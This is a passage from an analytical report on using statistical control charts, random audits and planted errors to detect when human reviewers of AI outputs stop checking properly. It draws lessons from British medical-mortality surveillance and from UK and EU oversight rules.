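Publishing the exact thresholds makes them easier to evade. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his numbers below any threshold he knew about, while many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion. An insider who deliberately approved harmful AI outputs could also stay within known thresholds.

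They therefore suggest making monitoring "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on. For AI review, this would mean telling staff beforehand what the log records and how the charts work, but waiting until afterwards to tell them which decisions an auditor examined and where the thresholds lay.

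Staff could reasonably object that it is unfair to judge them against a threshold they can't see, particularly if crossing it affects their pay. Secret thresholds also offer little protection against gaming. If the team overrides 8% of cases on average, a reviewer with 400 cases needs 16 overrides to stay above the lower three-sigma limit. A reviewer who doesn't know the limit can match the average by making 32, which takes only a little more effort. Random audits work better, because a reviewer who knows that someone will recheck 5% of approvals still can't tell which ones. An organisation could therefore publish its thresholds and keep only the audit sample and the planted errors secret.

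None of this removes the burden that surveillance places on reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could reuse monitoring data to evaluate performance, but the burden exists even if that never happens. A log accurate to the second shows when someone went to the toilet, helped a colleague or had a bad afternoon. Some defences make this worse, because checking whether a reviewer was working while the clock ran means recording which window was active and which files they opened.

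An organisation can make this monitoring less intrusive by charting teams instead of individuals, deleting raw decision times once it has calculated the monthly figures, and looking at one person's record only when it has a specific reason. But a team's chart can hide one reviewer who has stopped checking. That risk may be acceptable where mistakes are easy to reverse, but much less so where a single reviewer is the last safeguard against serious harm.

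## Does the warning come early enough, and what should it trigger?

A chart's lead time is the interval between its signal and the event the organisation wanted it to precede. That event can be the first harm, or the day someone discovers the problem by another route, such as a complaint. Suppose the first patient is harmed in March, the chart signals in June, and an inspector notices the problem in December. The lead time is six months when measured to discovery, but minus three months when measured to the first harm.

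In the earlier example, a team reviews 1,000 outputs a week, and its override rate drops from 10.7% to 4.5% when it starts to skim. A CUSUM of overrides designed to detect that drop, and set to give a false alarm about every two years, would signal after about 290 reviews on average, or a day and a half. If one in every 100 errors that get through causes serious harm, there is about an 18% chance of serious harm before the signal. A CUSUM that counted serious harms instead, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about seven weeks to signal, and about five serious harms would have occurred by then.

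The override chart is faster because it has far more data, but it slows down as the AI improves. With the better AI from the same example, skimming lowers the override rate by only about one percentage point if false overrides stay constant. The chart would then need about 3,300 reviews, or just over three weeks, to signal, and the chance of serious harm before then would be about a third.

These figures assume an abrupt change, independent decisions and a baseline period in which reviewers checked properly.

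### What a validation study would need

To show that override charts work as an early warning, a study would need an independent record of when review began to fail, for example from planted errors. The researchers would have to fix the chart's thresholds before seeing the results, and include teams whose review never failed so that they could count false alarms. They would also need a fair number of failures. If the charts signalled 16 out of 20 failures before anyone discovered them, the success rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%.

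The override records from Riyadh, Seoul and the Polish job centres can't provide this test because nobody independently established whether or when review had failed. The heart-sound experiment comes closer, since Schlicker and colleagues knew exactly when the AI's accuracy dropped, but they lowered the AI's performance rather than the reviewers'.

Surgery offers a model for such a study. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* replayed 23,020 coronary bypass admissions in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007 through an automated, risk-adjusted chart. The chart signalled when the odds of death within 30 days appeared to be at least twice as high as expected. The study then compared these signals with the state's public reports, counting each hospital's results for one year as one case. Of 83 cases, the chart flagged six, at three hospitals, and the state flagged five, at two hospitals.

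The two methods agreed closely, but both relied on deaths within 30 days. The comparison therefore shows that an automated chart can largely reproduce an official verdict, but it doesn't show that either method identifies poor care. Comparing an override chart with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a harder test, because those two measures could easily disagree.

### Two scandals replayed

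Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a chart would have signalled in two British medical scandals. Their method adds up the same kind of evidence as a CUSUM but doesn't reset to zero. They applied it to data on babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, and on older patients of the family doctor Harold Shipman.

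In Bristol, the chart could have signalled once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, while the operations were still going on. The date depends on the register because the chart needs an expected death rate for comparison. Bristol's own records could show how many babies had died, but not whether other hospitals would have lost fewer.

For Shipman, the signal could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and the comparison group. The later analysis discussed above put it at 1988. Police arrested him in 1998, so the signal could have come anywhere from about one to 13 years before discovery. Even the earliest signal would have come after the first harm, because the murders began in 1975.

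Both analyses had the advantage of hindsight, because researchers chose the cases already knowing that something had gone wrong. A national system would have to monitor every doctor and would put some innocent ones under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also tested a team of adult heart surgeons and found no significant departure from expected results, but one such result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur.

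### What happened when England ran the charts

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used CUSUM charts to monitor deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures in every general hospital trust in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals). When a chart signals, they decide whether to write to the trust's chief executive. If they do, they send a copy to the national regulator, now the Care Quality Commission (CQC).

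*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. The researchers sent 654 to trusts and withheld the rest, for instance because the expected number of deaths was below five or the trust had recently had the same alert. Of 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013, the CQC asked for 154 to be investigated. Trusts found care that could be improved in 106 of these (69%), and in 38 (25%) they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

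The 69% is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group. A trust that reviews its patients' notes after a warning letter will probably find something to improve, but so might a trust that reviews them without one. Cecil and colleagues cite research that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. They say only an independent comparison of notes from trusts with and without alerts could settle whether the charts point to worse care. Several of them worked in the unit that produces the alerts, although the team included outside researchers.

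Some alerts were probably due to chance. The designers set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% a year for each chart, because frequent false alarms would make hospitals lose confidence in the system. But with 135 trusts and 122 charts for each, that still gives about 16 false alarms a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates that chance could account for up to 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts generated between January 2011 and November 2013.

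The same study followed death rates before and after 172 alerts. After adjustment for case mix, the risk of death rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert and fell by 61% in the nine months after it. The letters can't explain most of that fall. In the three months before the alert, the average trust had 3.8 deaths a month from the condition in question, against about 2.0 expected. In the three months after, it had 2.5, against 1.9 expected. The letters arrived a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its threshold, so about two-thirds of the excess had disappeared before a letter would normally have come.

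Cecil and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted before the letter came. Or the death rate may have been high partly by chance and then returned to normal (regression to the mean). The same caution applies to an override rate that recovers after an organisation retrains its reviewers. A repeated test with planted errors would be better evidence that the training worked, provided the decision to retrain wasn't based on an unusually bad result from the same test.

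The figures also show that the average trust had about 12 more deaths from the condition than expected in the year before the chart signalled, although chance inflates that number. A chart of deaths can accumulate evidence only as patients die. An override chart can signal much sooner because it uses decisions, most of which harm nobody, but its signal is harder to interpret, since fewer overrides may just mean that the AI has improved.

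### Eleven alerts at Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire shows how long a signal can go without an effective response. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), the death rate among adults admitted as emergencies had been consistently higher than expected since April 2003. National monitoring began only in 2007, so the first alert came that July, more than four years later. Six more followed by March 2008, and another four after the Commission, then the regulator, opened its investigation.

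The trust could have acted earlier. It bought a monitoring system in early 2006 but only began to monitor patients' outcomes after a guide published in April 2007 showed 27% more deaths than expected. It then put much of its effort into finding out whether poor recording of diagnoses (coding) explained the figure, and assured the Commission that coding problems had caused the alerts. Some of its coding was poor, but the trust hadn't supplied enough detail to support its explanation, and the Commission calculated that the probability of so many alerts all being false was below one in 1,000.

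Investigators who visited in May 2008 found that receptionists with no clinical training were assessing patients in the emergency department because there were too few nurses. They immediately demanded urgent action. The visit established within days what could only be suspected from the charts. The Commission's routine ratings were less informative. In October 2008, during the investigation, the Commission published a rating of "good" for the quality of the trust's services, based largely on the trust's self-assessment.

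Imperial College London says that its alerts were part of the reason the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, opened its inquiry. That seems fair, but five of the 11 alerts came from the Commission's own monitoring, and concerns from local people also influenced its decision. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the investigators, 99 were critical or had had a poor experience. For AI review, complaints from people affected by the decisions could likewise expose a problem that the override chart didn't show, or confirm one that it did.

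The system was slow even when it worked as intended. After the median 15 weeks between signal and letter, the CQC took another 23 weeks to close a case. If an organisation took the same 38 weeks to deal with the skimming team in the earlier example, about 1,900 more errors would get through than if the team had stayed careful. Detecting the skimming a day sooner on the chart would make little difference by comparison.

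### Where to look for the cause

Investigators who start with the person whose numbers look bad will often blame someone for a fault in the data. To avoid this, Mohammed and colleagues proposed a fixed order of investigation in a 2004 study of family doctors whom the Shipman inquiry had flagged for high patient mortality. *Using SPC in Healthcare* lists the order, from most to least likely explanation, as the data, the case mix, structure and resources, the process of care, and finally the individual carer. The investigators stop at the first level with a credible explanation backed by both numbers and other evidence. If no level has one, they treat the signal as a false alarm. The team should include the staff whose results are in question, because they may know things that the data don't show.

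For AI review, a similar order would be:

| Possible cause | Closest equivalent in healthcare | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | Data | Whether automatic approvals have started to count as human ones |
| AI version | Case mix | Whether the change began on the day of an update |
| Case mix | Case mix | Whether the change remains within each type of case |
| Interface | Process of care | Whether a new screen, default button or summary appeared |
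| Workload | Structure and resources | Whether outputs per reviewer or session length rose |
| Reviewer | Carer | Whether one person changed while colleagues with similar cases didn't |

The AI version comes early because an update affects every reviewer at once and takes only minutes to look up. An update that coincides with the change in overrides doesn't prove that the AI improved, so experts still need to check a sample of outputs from before and after. The reviewer comes last because a change in one person's behaviour often has a cause higher up the table, such as a doubled queue.

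The rule of stopping at the first credible explanation is risky. Mid Staffordshire looked no further than its data, which really were poor, but its care was poor too. The English alerts suggest that this combination is common. Trusts found coding problems in 77 of the 154 investigations, and in 55 of those 77 they also found problems with care. A manager who finds a logging fault should therefore correct the log and check whether the signal disappears.

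The order also ranks causes by likelihood, not urgency. Working through six levels could take weeks, during which careless reviewers would go on approving errors. It makes sense to start a second review of accepted outputs on the first day, because that shows whether more errors are getting through, whatever the cause.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also recommends looking at the system before the person. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, it suggests asking why the procedures and the number of alerts made that possible. But investigators who always blame the system would miss failures caused by a reviewer who knowingly approves harmful outputs.

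### From a sample audit to a suspension

The response to a signal should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a missed error could do. A cheap initial response lets an organisation set a sensitive threshold, because a false alarm then costs only a few hours' work. One possible scale is:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One chart signals | Check the log and the AI version, and have someone re-examine 300 accepted outputs |
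| The audit finds more missed errors than before | Shorten sessions or queues, plant more errors, and add a second reviewer for high-risk outputs |
| The catch rate is below the organisation's minimum | Require two approvals for high-risk outputs, or have people decide those cases before seeing the AI's answer |
| Errors that could cause irreversible harm are getting through, or nobody can restore the catch rate | Suspend the AI for the affected work and use a fallback |

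The figures from the earlier example can set the trigger for the second level. Among 300 accepted outputs, the audit would find about 7 errors on average if the team was careful and 22 if it was skimming. If the organisation acts on 13 or more, it will act unnecessarily about 2% of the time and miss the skimming about 2% of the time. These rates hold only if the second reviewer finds every error. If the team was skimming, a reviewer who finds only half the errors would usually report about 11, and the organisation would probably do nothing.

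If a single missed error could be disastrous, the organisation should act without waiting for the audit. It could add a second reviewer for irreversible actions on the day of the signal, then remove that reviewer if the audit finds nothing wrong.

Charting override rates, latency and planted errors separately for each type of work would keep detail that could be lost if one combined score decided the level of response. English regulators tried a similar score, which combined 150 indicators for each hospital trust. Cecil and colleagues cite a study of 103 inspections which found that this score couldn't predict the inspectors' ratings, possibly because it was too coarse to pick up poor care in one part of a hospital.

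Suspending the AI can make decisions worse. In the skimming team's case, 7% of final decisions are wrong. If staff working without the AI would get 12% wrong, turning it off would increase errors, and repairing the review would be better. A suspension can also be based on bad data. The University of Cambridge describes how funnel plots contributed to two decisions about children's heart surgery. An inquiry in 2010 led to surgery ending in Oxford, while in 2013 an analysis of revised data contributed to a decision to restart it in Leeds. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand what would justify switching the AI back on, for instance a catch rate above the minimum on 100 new planted errors, and recheck the figures as soon as it suspends the AI.

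A fallback also needs preparation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests in its audit toolkit that organisations agree how long the fallback will be used while developers fix the AI, and keep the option of a partly or fully manual process. The manual option works only if enough staff still know how to do the job without the AI.

### What regulators ask for

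The ICO's toolkit page, *Human review*, comes closest to requiring the data that override charts need. The ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override AI decisions, keep caseloads manageable, and make sure reviewers have the authority to challenge the AI. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", which resembles planting errors in that reviewers receive deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO expects organisations to set and document their own target accuracy rates and tolerances, but these tolerances apply to errors in the system's outputs, not to the share of errors that reviewers catch.

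The quality of review also matters under UK law. Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection regulation, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and significant decisions made this way require extra safeguards. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It sets no minimum override rate or review time. But if reviewers gradually stop checking, a process that began as decision support could become automated decision-making under the law.

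The ICO found that this had already happened in recruitment. Most of the employers it engaged with thought their hiring tools only supported decisions, yet managers often concentrated on high-scoring candidates and barely looked at the rest. An overall override rate could hide this pattern. Suppose a tool rates 200 candidates green, 300 amber and 500 red, and a manager changes the outcome for 20% of the greens, 10% of the ambers and none of the reds. The overall rate is 7%, which might look healthy even though the reds, half of all candidates, received no real review. An employer would need a separate rate for each colour to see the problem.

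The ICO has also drafted new guidance on automated decisions. The draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), says the guidance will help organisations determine whether human involvement is meaningful. It cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The recruitment findings are a reason for caution about such answers, because those employers also believed their managers were reviewing candidates properly.

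The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much people rely on a system's outputs. It cites the 95% agreement rate for Spain's VioGén system as a reason to question whether police officers were exercising independent judgement, but doesn't propose a maximum acceptable rate. It also points out that harm may already have occurred when people check only a sample of automated decisions afterwards, so it suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. Its paper offers practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law.

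Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 will require deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Deployers will also have to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Neither article specifies an acceptable override rate, catch rate or decision latency.

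Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where workload and management affect it. Override monitoring has the same problem, because the deployer knows who reviewed what and how busy they were, while the provider knows what changed in the latest version of the AI. Unless they share this information, neither can easily tell whether overrides fell because the AI improved or because reviewing got worse.

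They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which an override log doesn't record.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has delayed the EU AI Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the human oversight requirements. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will take effect in August 2028. A deployer that starts logging now could use the extra time to collect and check a baseline.
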